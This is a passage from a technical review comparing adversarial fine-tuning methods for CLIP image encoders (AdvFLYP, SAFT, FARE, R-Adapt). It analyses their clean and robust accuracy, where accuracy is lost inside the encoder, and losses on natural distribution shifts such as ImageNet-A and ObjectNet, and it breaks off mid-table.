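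- The prompts. The original ViT-B/32 scores 62.2% on ImageNet in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, who averaged several prompts per class, and 59.7% in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*.
- The result on each dataset, and whether the average includes the training dataset.
- The chance level of each dataset.
- The non-robust counterpart and its clean accuracy in the same test. The original CLIP can serve as the counterpart only for encoders fine-tuned from it.

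## AdvFLYP: fine-tuning on web image-caption pairs

TeCoA and most of its successors fine-tune CLIP on labelled photographs, although CLIP was pretrained on captioned images from the web. Xing and colleagues used CLIP's pretraining method for fine-tuning, but applied it to attacked images. They call this AdvFLYP, after FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), a 2023 method for fine-tuning without attacks. AdvFLYP changes both the data and the objective, so either could explain an improvement over TeCoA.

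### The objective and the attack

The loss is CLIP's original contrastive loss, computed on attacked images. For a batch of N image-caption pairs (x_i, t_i), training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\dots,\|\delta_N\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

TeCoA compares every image with the same 1,000 class prompts, while AdvFLYP compares it with the 256 captions in the current batch, which change at each step. Web captions mention car models, dishes and places, so the encoder is penalized for discarding such details even when no ImageNet class refers to them.

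AdvFLYP's attack also uses PGD to optimise the perturbations of all the images in a batch together, whereas TeCoA's attack perturbs each image independently. Half of AdvFLYP's loss measures how well each caption can be matched to its own image among all those in the batch, so the attack can move a picture of a beach towards the caption of a red car and make the car's own picture a worse match by comparison.

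AdvFLYP trains only the image encoder. When Xing and colleagues trained the text encoder too, average clean accuracy fell from 55.8% to 53.8% and robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%. Batches smaller than 256 gave poor results, and batches of 512 and 1,024 raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

The full version, AdvFLYP-full, adds two regularizers. The output-level one has the same two terms as PMG-AFT's, but its probabilities cover the captions in the batch instead of class names. The embedding-level one is

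$$L_{\text{emb}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\|U_{\text{adv}}-U_{\text{ori-adv}}\|_F+\|U_{\text{adv}}-U_{\text{clean}}\|_F\Big)$$

Each row of U is one image's embedding, scaled to length 1. The new encoder produces U_adv from the attacked images and U_clean from the unmodified images, while the original CLIP produces U_ori-adv from the attacked images. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

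### Accuracy on 14 datasets

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on one million pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. They used two PGD steps at 1/255. They retrained the competing methods on ImageNet, which has slightly more images. The table gives averages over 14 zero-shot datasets, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| ViT-B/32 encoder | Clean | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
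|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | – | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 10.7 | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 7.8 | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 2.6 | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 7.8 | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP-full | 55.84% | 6.2 | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

Without any regularizer, AdvFLYP matched PMG-AFT's clean accuracy and was slightly more robust. The full version beat PMG-AFT by 1.6 points on clean images and 3.9 points under attack at 1/255.

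FARE lost much less clean accuracy but was much less robust. As in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the FARE encoder used here is probably weaker than the one Schlarmann and colleagues trained, so the results don't show whether AdvFLYP improves on a well-trained FARE.

The gains over TeCoA were largest on datasets that ImageNet's classes cover poorly. Unregularized AdvFLYP scored 10.9 points higher on Stanford Cars and 8.9 points higher on Food-101. It scored 2.3 points lower on Oxford Pets, where training on ImageNet's many dog breeds helps. AdvFLYP-full still did poorly on satellite images, scoring 24.4% on EuroSAT, compared with 38.3% for the original CLIP.

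ImageNet itself was a zero-shot dataset for AdvFLYP-full, which lost 7.3 points there, about as much as on the others.

### Separating the data from the objective

To test the effect of the loss alone, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet with the contrastive loss, using class prompts as captions. This gave 51.7% clean and 31.2% robust accuracy, close to TeCoA's 51.4% and 32.2%. Fine-tuning on web pairs with the same loss gave 54.3% and 34.9%. The improvement therefore came from the data, though the contrastive loss was at a disadvantage on ImageNet. In a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, over a fifth share their class with another image, and the loss counts the other image's identical prompt as a mismatch.

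Web pairs differ from labelled ImageNet in both their images and their texts. Xing and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet image in up to 50 words. Fine-tuning on these descriptions with the contrastive loss and both regularizers gave 36.9% robust accuracy, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 37.7% for AdvFLYP-full. Most of AdvFLYP-full's robustness advantage over PMG-AFT therefore did not require web images. The paper does not report clean accuracy for this encoder, so the experiment does not show whether descriptions alone would also reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

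Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, directly compare captions with class labels. Their method, QT-AFT, adds a contrastive loss on generated captions to the FARE loss. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at 4/255, once with captions and once with class labels. Average clean accuracy on 16 zero-shot datasets was 49.7% with labels and 51.6% with captions, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.3% with labels and 25.8% with captions. FARE alone reached 50.3% clean and 22.4% robust accuracy, so adding labels slightly lowered clean accuracy and adding captions raised it.

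The effect of captions on clean accuracy varied widely between datasets. They improved it by 12.7 points on Stanford Cars and 11.2 on Food-101, but lowered it by 5.3 on Flowers and 4.1 on CIFAR-10. Full sentences seem to add little beyond their nouns. When Waseda and colleagues kept only the nouns, clean accuracy was 51.1% and robust accuracy 25.6%, both within half a point of the results with full captions.

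As a control, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP without attacks on 100,000 web images with captions, and separately on 100,000 ImageNet images. Average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets was 62.1% after web data and 60.5% after ImageNet, against 62.0% for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on web pairs did not lower clean accuracy, which suggests that nearly all of AdvFLYP's 7.8-point loss comes from training on attacked images. Better data can prevent the forgetting that narrow data causes, but that forgetting was only a small part of the loss from adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. This split between the effects of data and attacks is approximate because the control runs were much smaller than the adversarial ones.

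### Does matching embeddings help?

Xing and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues, who developed PMG-AFT, about embedding-level regularization. Xing's team tested both kinds of regularizer on both objectives, using AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Regularizer | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.35% | 32.17% | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| Output-level | 54.25% | 33.89% | 53.86% | 37.40% |
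| Embedding-level | 52.31% | 32.94% | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| Both | 54.22% | 33.88% | 55.84% | 37.74% |

In AdvFLYP, matching embeddings mainly protected clean accuracy, while matching outputs mainly improved robustness. With only the embedding-level term, AdvFLYP lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy, the least of any of its versions, and was still more robust than PMG-AFT.

Wang and colleagues had found that matching embeddings by L2 distance was worse than using no regularizer at all. But they also tried cosine distance, which gave 53.0% clean accuracy, 6.0 points above TeCoA, and 24.5% robust accuracy, 2.4 points below it. Their own results thus include a case where matching embeddings helped clean accuracy. The choice of distance probably explains part of the disagreement, because AdvFLYP's regularizer is closer to the cosine version. For two embeddings u and v of length 1,

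$$\|u-v\|_2^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$$

so AdvFLYP's term ignores differences in length, as cosine distance does and an L2 distance between unscaled embeddings does not.

Xing and colleagues argue instead that web images are noisy and that attacks based on captions distort embeddings more than attacks based on class labels, so AdvFLYP has a greater need for a term that holds embeddings in place. Measurements by Waseda and colleagues give this little support. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings was 0.60 after a label-based attack and 0.58 after a caption-based one. These measurements used generated captions, however, and noisy web captions could have a larger effect.

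The strength of the regularizer may matter too. At a batch size of 256, Xing and colleagues' formula for the embedding-level term makes it about 16 times weaker than their pseudocode does, because the pseudocode averages the distances of individual images. They did not tune the weights of the two regularizers, and Wang and colleagues replaced the output-level terms with embedding-level ones rather than using both, so neither team has shown how well the embedding-level term can perform.

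### More images or more varied images?

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports results for the same methods trained on Tiny-ImageNet and on full ImageNet. One version of SAFT, which uses class descriptions from a model that has seen example images, averaged 56.0% clean accuracy after training on Tiny-ImageNet and 63.7% after training on ImageNet. Each average covers 15 datasets, 14 of which are shared, and the remaining one is the dataset used for the other training run. On the 14 shared datasets, the averages are 56.6% and 63.3%.

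The table below also leaves out PCAM, whose near-chance scores distort the averages. Robust accuracy is measured under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255.

| Training method | Clean, Tiny-ImageNet | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, Tiny-ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 53.7% | 63.9% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| TeCoA | 42.6% | 54.3% | 25.3% | 33.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.5% | 55.4% | 26.9% | 34.6% |
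| FARE | 60.2% | 59.3% | 19.0% | 32.5% |
| SAFT | 57.1% | 63.7% | 33.6% | 33.1% |

The first row is a non-robust counterpart, CLIP fine-tuned on unmodified images from the same dataset. (The column headed "Original CLIP" in the earlier table of TeCoA's losses by dataset is this fine-tuned copy, so those losses are relative to it and not to the original CLIP.)

Moving to ImageNet raised TeCoA's clean accuracy by 11.7 points and the counterpart's by 10.1, so TeCoA still trailed by 9.5 points, down from 11.1. The larger dataset mostly reduced ordinary forgetting and did much less to reduce the accuracy lost by training on attacked images.

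FARE fits this explanation, since it has no ordinary forgetting to reduce. Its clean accuracy hardly changed, but its robust accuracy rose by 13.5 points. SAFT gained 6.6 points of clean accuracy at nearly the same robustness. Its regularizer had already prevented some forgetting on Tiny-ImageNet, where SAFT scored higher than its unregularized counterpart.

The datasets in these comparisons differ in both size and variety, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. ImageNet has about 13 times as many training images as Tiny-ImageNet, five times as many classes, and much higher resolution. Training lasted ten epochs on Tiny-ImageNet and one on ImageNet, so the encoders processed similar numbers of images in total, but the Tiny-ImageNet encoder processed each image ten times. Similarly, in a smaller comparison by Wang and colleagues, the PMG-AFT encoder averaged 26.1% robust accuracy after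 training on CIFAR-100 and 32.0% after training on Tiny-ImageNet, but those datasets also differ in size, number of classes and resolution.

The two 100,000-image controls come closer to isolating the effect of variety because they hold dataset size fixed. Fine-tuning on web data gave 1.7 points more clean accuracy than fine-tuning on ImageNet, but neither control was trained with attacks, and the datasets differed in their texts as well as their images. Captioned ImageNet and the web pairs are also similar in size, but that comparison covers only robust accuracy, which was 0.8 points higher with web pairs.

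The best evidence on the effect of dataset size comes from AdvFLYP-full, which Xing and colleagues trained on different numbers of web image-caption pairs. Going from 100,000 to one million pairs raised clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 37.7%. However, a larger random sample also covers more subjects, and the number of weight updates may have grown too, so the gains may not come from size alone.

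Both accuracies were still rising at one million pairs. If every further tenfold increase in pairs recovered another 2.2 points, matching the original CLIP's clean accuracy would take about 700 million pairs. This is a crude extrapolation from two data points, but adversarial pretraining has already used billions of pairs.

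## Swapping layers to find where clean accuracy is lost

Fine-tuning on better data reduces the loss of clean accuracy, but most of the loss remains. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, a paper on vision-language models (VLMs), Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the encoder. They built hybrids of the original CLIP encoder and a robust one, and measured how clean and robust accuracy changed as they took more layers from the robust encoder. If robustness comes from some layers and most of the clean accuracy loss from others, it may be possible to keep the robustness without most of the loss.

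### Replacing one module at a time

CLIP's vision transformers cut an image into square patches. An embedding layer turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and the tokens pass through a stack of blocks (24 in ViT-L/14). Each block has an attention module, which combines information across tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately.

Nie and colleagues started with the original CLIP and replaced its embedding layer with FARE's. They then replaced one module at a time towards the output, starting with the attention module of the first block and keeping all earlier replacements. Such hybrids can work because FARE begins as a copy of CLIP, so its layers still produce roughly the kind of input that the next layer was trained on.

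On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0% to 55.0% with FARE's embedding layer and to 80.7% with its first attention module. The original CLIP scores 88.1% on the clean images, so the remaining modules could add little. Results were similar on Caltech-101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and with modules from TeCoA.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two layers represent the same images, also pointed to the start of the encoder. Let X and Y hold the two layers' outputs, with one row per image and the mean of each column subtracted. In its common linear form,

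$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

If each layer gave a single number per image, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two layers' numbers. Outputs of (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2) for three images have a CKA of 1, while (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1) have a CKA of 0. CKA ignores rotations of the outputs, so two layers can score 1 even if the next layer could not use one in place of the other. Swapping modules is a more direct test because it measures the effect on accuracy.

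### How the first layers block an attack

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Nie and colleagues found that the embedding layers of robust encoders suppress high frequencies, like a low-pass filter.

This should block many attacks on CLIP. In their earlier study of the test-time defence CSR, Nie and colleagues measured how strongly CLIP's loss responds to each frequency, and found that about 90% of the response was in the middle and high frequencies. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255.

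In the robust encoders TeCoA and FARE, the first attention module gives nearly the same output whatever the picture shows. Nie and colleagues compared the module's outputs for pairs of unrelated ImageNet photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in the original CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. In FARE, even a plain white image and a photograph give outputs with a similarity of 0.948. Information about the picture still reaches later layers, because each module's output is added to its input instead of replacing it.

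Attention modules have several parallel parts, called heads. To find which ones mattered, the team computed each head's Shapley value, its average contribution to robust accuracy over different combinations of the other heads. The heads that helped most attended to blank, bright regions of the image, not to objects.

### Separating the tradeoff from overfitting

Replacing a layer is a tradeoff if it raises robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, but if it lowers both, it is only harmful, and a better training method could in principle avoid that harm.

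Nie and colleagues found that replacing the early layers raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, which FARE was fine-tuned on. They interpret this as the intrinsic tradeoff. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species that FARE had not trained on, replacing further layers gradually lowered both accuracies. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the deeper layers had adapted to ImageNet's images in ways that do not suit other images. Both accuracies also fell on Food-101 and Stanford Cars.

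The three datasets with a steady decline in clean accuracy all have closely related classes, such as similar flowers or car models, which the model could easily confuse after a small error in the deeper layers. The lack of training on these datasets may not explain the decline, because FARE had not trained on Caltech-101 or CIFAR-10 either, and clean accuracy on those two levelled off after the early replacements.

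"Overfitting" cannot mean ordinary forgetting here, since FARE avoids that. The harmful changes in its deeper layers must come from training on attacked images.

### R-Adapt

If the deeper updates mostly do harm, it should be better to leave those layers alone. R-Adapt (Adversarial Robustness Adaptation) freezes all of CLIP's weights and makes two changes near the input. The first is a fixed filter that weakens high frequencies:

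$$\tilde{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\mathcal{F}(x)\odot e^{-D^2/(2D_0^2)}\right),\qquad D_0=40$$

The Fourier transform 𝓕 splits the image into frequencies, and D is the distance of each frequency from zero. The filter keeps 61% of a pattern that repeats 40 times across the image, 14% of one that repeats 80 times, and 2% of one that repeats 112 times, the finest that fits across 224 pixels.

The second change mixes the first attention module's output h with a fixed "anchor" A, which is the same for every image:

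$$\hat{h}=\alpha A+\beta h$$

The anchor can be the original CLIP's response to a white image, which requires no training, or the response of a robust encoder such as FARE to the same image. With FARE's anchor, α = 1.2 and β = 0, so the module's own output is discarded. The third option, R-Adapt⁺, learns the anchor from 2,000 attacked ImageNet images and uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

The table gives averages over 16 datasets, including ImageNet. The team trained TeCoA and FARE at 4/255 on all of ImageNet. APGD is the first attack in AutoAttack.

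| Encoder | Clean | Clean accuracy loss (points) | PGD at 4/255 | APGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 49.6% | 20.2 | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE⁴ | 56.2% | 13.6 | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, CLIP's anchor | 66.2% | 3.6 | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, TeCoA's anchor | 65.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% | 53.8% |
| R-Adapt, FARE's anchor | 64.5% | 5.3 | 53.8% | 55.6% |
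| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 2.8 | 53.5% | 57.2% |

R-Adapt⁺ lost about a fifth as much clean accuracy as FARE. Its robust accuracy was higher than FARE's under APGD and about the same under PGD. It also preserved more of CLIP's ability to find the right caption for a photograph. On the Flickr30k dataset, the top-ranked caption was correct for 86.0% of clean images with the original CLIP, 83.6% with R-Adapt⁺ and 78.3% with FARE.

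The clean results give a rough estimate of where accuracy is lost. Imitating the early layers lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for TeCoA and 5.3 for FARE. The complete encoders lost a further 15.9 and 8.3 points respectively, presumably in the deeper layers. The early losses are similar, but the later loss is nearly twice as large for TeCoA. This is plausible if TeCoA's fixed list of class names most distorts the deeper layers, which do more to combine details into recognisable objects. The estimate assumes that R-Adapt's filter and anchor imitate the early layers of a robust encoder well.

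Nie and colleagues also tested the filter and the anchor separately. The filter alone lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on Caltech-256 and by 5.0 on Food-101, which would be expected if similar dishes differ mainly in fine detail. On EuroSAT, accuracy fell by 2.8 points with the filter alone and by 8.6 with both the filter and the anchor, whereas FARE⁴ lost 44.3 points in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. Removing fine detail is therefore unlikely to explain most of FARE's accuracy loss on satellite images, unless FARE removes much more of it than this filter does.

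### Do the robust accuracies conflict with earlier tests?

The hybrid's 80.7% accuracy on Caltech-256 looks surprisingly high compared with the 64.1% that Schlarmann and colleagues measured for the full FARE⁴ encoder on a Caltech dataset.

| | Nie and colleagues | Schlarmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Encoder | CLIP with FARE's first modules | Complete FARE⁴ |
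| Architecture | Probably ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 |
| Dataset | Caltech-256 | "CalTech" |
| Attack | APGD | APGD with two different losses, 100 steps each |

The architecture is probably the same, because the original CLIP's average of 69.8% matches the CSR study's average for ViT-L/14. ViT-B/16 averaged 63.6% in that study. The dataset may differ, because "CalTech" could mean Caltech-101, as in the earlier tables, or Caltech-256, whose paper Schlarmann and colleagues cite. The encoders certainly differ, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. A hybrid could be more robust than the complete FARE⁴ if FARE's deeper layers reduce robustness.

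The results for the complete encoder are harder to reconcile. Nie and colleagues found that FARE⁴'s accuracy fell from 56.2% on clean images to 52.8% under APGD at 4/255, so it kept 94% of its clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues found that it kept only 53% of its clean accuracy. The two averages cover different datasets, and the second attack used an additional loss, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

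A likelier explanation, as with CSR, is that the attacked images were made to fool the original CLIP and then reused on the other encoders. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with FARE⁴, its caption score was 105.3 on such reused images but 40.9 when they attacked it directly.

Several other results support this conclusion. FAB, another part of AutoAttack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. FARE's accuracy under FAB was 54.8% at both 2/255 and 4/255, and R-Adapt⁺ scored 62.4% at both. If FAB had attacked these encoders, some images should have been classified correctly at 2/255 but not at 4/255. If it had attacked the original CLIP instead, doubling the limit would leave the attacked images unchanged, because that model is so fragile that nearly every perturbation FAB finds for it probably fits within 2/255.

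R-Adapt with CLIP's anchor scored 48.4% under APGD and 39.2% under PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. When Nie and colleagues trained the R-Adapt⁺ anchor for 20 epochs instead of 10, its robust accuracy on Caltech-256 reached 89.5%, higher than the original CLIP's clean accuracy.

### No adaptive attack on R-Adapt

Nie and colleagues tested R-Adapt against PGD, C&W and all four parts of AutoAttack, but they don't describe an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the filter and the anchor. Building one should be easy because the filter is a fixed linear operation and the anchor is a constant. An attacker can compute gradients through both and look for perturbations in the frequencies the filter lets through.

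Such a test is more important because of how R-Adapt⁺ is trained. Ordinary adversarial training makes new perturbations at every step. But when Nie and colleagues applied R-Adapt⁺ to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, they made all 2,000 attacked images before training the anchor on them. If they did the same for CLIP, the anchor was trained to withstand attacks on the original encoder but not attacks on itself.

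R-Adapt may still provide some real robustness, since low-frequency attacks on CLIP need much larger budgets. The amount is unknown, and outsiders could not easily measure it because the *R-Adapt* repository still listed the code as "coming soon" in March 2026.

The same doubt applies to the layer-swapping results. If the attacked images were made for the original CLIP, the jump to 80.7% shows only that FARE's first modules stop perturbations aimed at a different encoder. An attacker who targeted the hybrid might get perturbations past those modules and fool the unprotected layers after them. FARE's deeper layers could then contribute far more to robustness than the experiment suggests.

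The decline on Flowers102 would also need a different explanation. Reused images harm a robust encoder so little that its robust accuracy stays close to its clean accuracy, and the two would fall together even if the deeper layers did help against a direct attack. Clean accuracy is measured without any attack, so those results remain good evidence that FARE's deeper layers cause much of its loss on flowers, food and cars. They can't show whether that loss is avoidable overfitting or a necessary consequence of robustness.

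## Losses on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and other natural distribution shifts

Most of the zero-shot datasets so far have classes that ImageNet lacks, such as car models or flower species. Robust encoders suffer some of their largest losses on datasets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. TeCoA's fixed list of class names probably explains little of the loss on these datasets, because the list already contains the right answers.

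### What each dataset changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is later given. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) call a shift synthetic if someone altered existing images, for instance with adversarial perturbations or a change of contrast, and natural if it comes from how people took, drew or chose the pictures. Their main tests use five natural shifts.

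- **ImageNet-V2** repeats the ImageNet test set with new images. Its makers collected them independently but followed a similar procedure, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) explains.
- **ImageNet-R** has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has sketches instead of photographs.
- **ObjectNet** has photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
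- **ImageNet-A** has unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all of which a ResNet-50 misclassified.

### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

For models trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the ImageNet test set predicts accuracy on these datasets well. Before CLIP, no training technique had consistently produced models that scored far above this trend. CLIP's best version and the original ResNet-50 both score about 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scores 77% on ImageNet-A, while the ResNet-50 scores close to zero. That comparison is unfair because the ResNet-50's mistakes determined which images went into ImageNet-A, but CLIP also scored above the trend on the other four datasets.

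Effective robustness measures how far a model f is above the trend:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Here Acc_ref is accuracy on ImageNet, Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted dataset, and β is the curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. Suppose such models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 40% on a shifted dataset, and those with 80% typically score 47%. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 60% on the shifted dataset has an effective robustness of 20 points. If fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy to 80% and leaves its accuracy on the shifted dataset at 60%, its effective robustness falls to 13 points, even though it has not lost accuracy on either dataset.

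Robustness to natural distribution shifts is measured on unmodified images, without any attack, so a drop there is an ordinary loss of clean accuracy.

### Robust encoders on the five datasets

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 versions of TeCoA and FARE on all five. The table gives clean accuracy.

| ViT-L/14 encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
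|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 69.8% | 87.8% | 59.6% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| TeCoA² | 80.1% | 70.5% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 47.6% | 32.5% |
| FARE² | 74.5% | 67.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 74.9% | 64.1% | 74.4% | 54.2% | 39.6% | 19.8% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.8% | 62.2% | 80.2% | 56.7% | 43.9% | 23.7% |

The original CLIP scores about 70% on each of ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. FARE⁴ lost 7.6 points on ImageNet-V2, 25.0 on ObjectNet and 47.1 on ImageNet-A, so starting accuracy can't explain the difference. TeCoA² gained 4.6 points on ImageNet but lost 38.3 on ImageNet-A. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-A, which is its accuracy relative to what its ImageNet accuracy predicts, fell by more than 38 points because the ImageNet gain raised the predicted accuracy.

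FARE² lost only 2.3 points on ImageNet-R and none on ImageNet-Sketch, but smaller encoders may lose more. Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with FARE at 4/255 and measured 57.0% on ImageNet-R and 35.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. The original ViT-B/16 scored 77.6% and 48.2% in tests by Wortsman and colleagues. This implies losses of about 21 and 13 points, though different prompts could account for a few of them.

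FARE⁴ also gains very little robustness on ImageNet-A in return for the accuracy it loses there. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy is 2.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 9.7% on ObjectNet and 35.4% on ImageNet.

### Why ImageNet-A and ObjectNet suffer most

One likely cause is the loss of fine detail. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes, as measured by adding random noise to unmodified images. It may also make the encoder fail to register small objects and faint textures.

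Accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet seems to depend more on fine detail than accuracy on the other datasets. OpenAI released a second ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it beat the standard version by 6.7 points on ImageNet-A and 2.8 on ObjectNet, but by no more than 1.4 on ImageNet and the other three. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 336-pixel version also had some extra training. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet also lose the most accuracy from adversarial fine-tuning. Sketches, by contrast, consist largely of outlines, which should survive a loss of texture. A more direct test would be to blur the ImageNet-A images and measure how far the original CLIP's accuracy falls.

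The way ImageNet-A's images were selected probably matters too. They are photographs on which the usual cues misled a conventional classifier, so even a model that classifies them correctly may do so by a narrow margin. Consistent with this, under attack at 4/255, FARE⁴ keeps about half of its clean accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but only 22% on ObjectNet and 11% on ImageNet-A. If the margins were already narrow in the original CLIP, a modest shift in the embeddings would change many more predictions on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-V2.

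OpenAI's CLIP is also unusually good at ImageNet-A, as Wang and colleagues point out. Another non-robust ViT-L/14, trained on the public LAION-400M dataset, scores 72.8% on ImageNet but only 46.5% on ImageNet-A. FARE² scores 5.9 points lower than that model on ImageNet-A. Some of the loss on ImageNet-A may therefore be the loss of an advantage specific to OpenAI's model and its private training data. I would not expect a robust version of the LAION model to lose 30 points on ImageNet-A, but the loss of that advantage can't fully explain FARE⁴'s score of 23.7%.

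*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offers a third explanation, that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on backgrounds. A classifier can recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and ObjectNet removes such clues by placing objects in unusual settings. Moayeri et al. compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. The robust networks' accuracy fell in proportion to their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur but leaves each object in its usual setting, and fell by more than that on ObjectNet.

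One theory is that a model under attack benefits from using more clues, because an attacker whose total perturbation is limited has to spread it over all of them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel at once, so the benefit appears only when the background clues are harder to erase than the object's own features. For example, a change of 4/255 per pixel may hide a faint texture but can't make a lawn look like a lake.

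The evidence is weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, the kind used on CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures with backgrounds from random classes. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks (which limit the total size of the change) lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, compared with only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. None of the networks was a CLIP encoder.

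Wang and colleagues blame severe overfitting to ImageNet, whose images they consider too uniform. The clearest example is TGA-ZSR, which in a comparison by Waseda and colleagues reached 83.4% on ImageNet, about 15 points above the original ViT-B/16, but only 52.4% on ImageNet-R, about 25 points below it. Overfitting explains FARE's losses less well, because FARE uses no labels and lost accuracy on ImageNet too. It also lost least on ImageNet-Sketch, which looks least like ImageNet and where overfitting should have hurt it most. More varied data may still help, since ΔCLIP, a larger encoder trained adversarially from scratch on web data, scores 63.3% on ObjectNet.

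### How much ordinary fine-tuning would have lost

Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces CLIP's accuracy under natural shifts even without adversarial attacks. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a model's final layer. Averaged over ten shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on images like those in training (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted images (59% against 66%).

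They call the cause feature distortion. For example, suppose an encoder computes x₁ + x₂ and a final layer multiplies the result by v, which starts at 1. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training image. Linear probing raises v to 2, which is right for all images. Full fine-tuning raises both v and the encoder's weight on x₁ to about 1.41, which gives the right output on training images because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. But the weight on x₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1, so an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gets 1.41 instead of 2.

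In this example, starting with a correct final layer would prevent the damage. Kumar and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training the final layer first made the encoder's features change 10 to 100 times less and raised accuracy on shifted images by 10 points. TeCoA has a similar advantage, since its final layer consists of CLIP's text embeddings. But Wortsman and colleagues also started from those embeddings, and full fine-tuning of the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 still lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 77.7% to 65.4%. Training only the final layer lowered it to 76.1%, so most of the damage came from changes to the encoder.

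The next table compares these losses with those of the robust encoders. Negative numbers are gains.

| Dataset | TeCoA² loss (points) | FARE² loss (points) | TeCoA² loss minus FARE² loss | Ordinary fine-tuning loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −4.6 | 1.0 | −5.6 | −9.6 |
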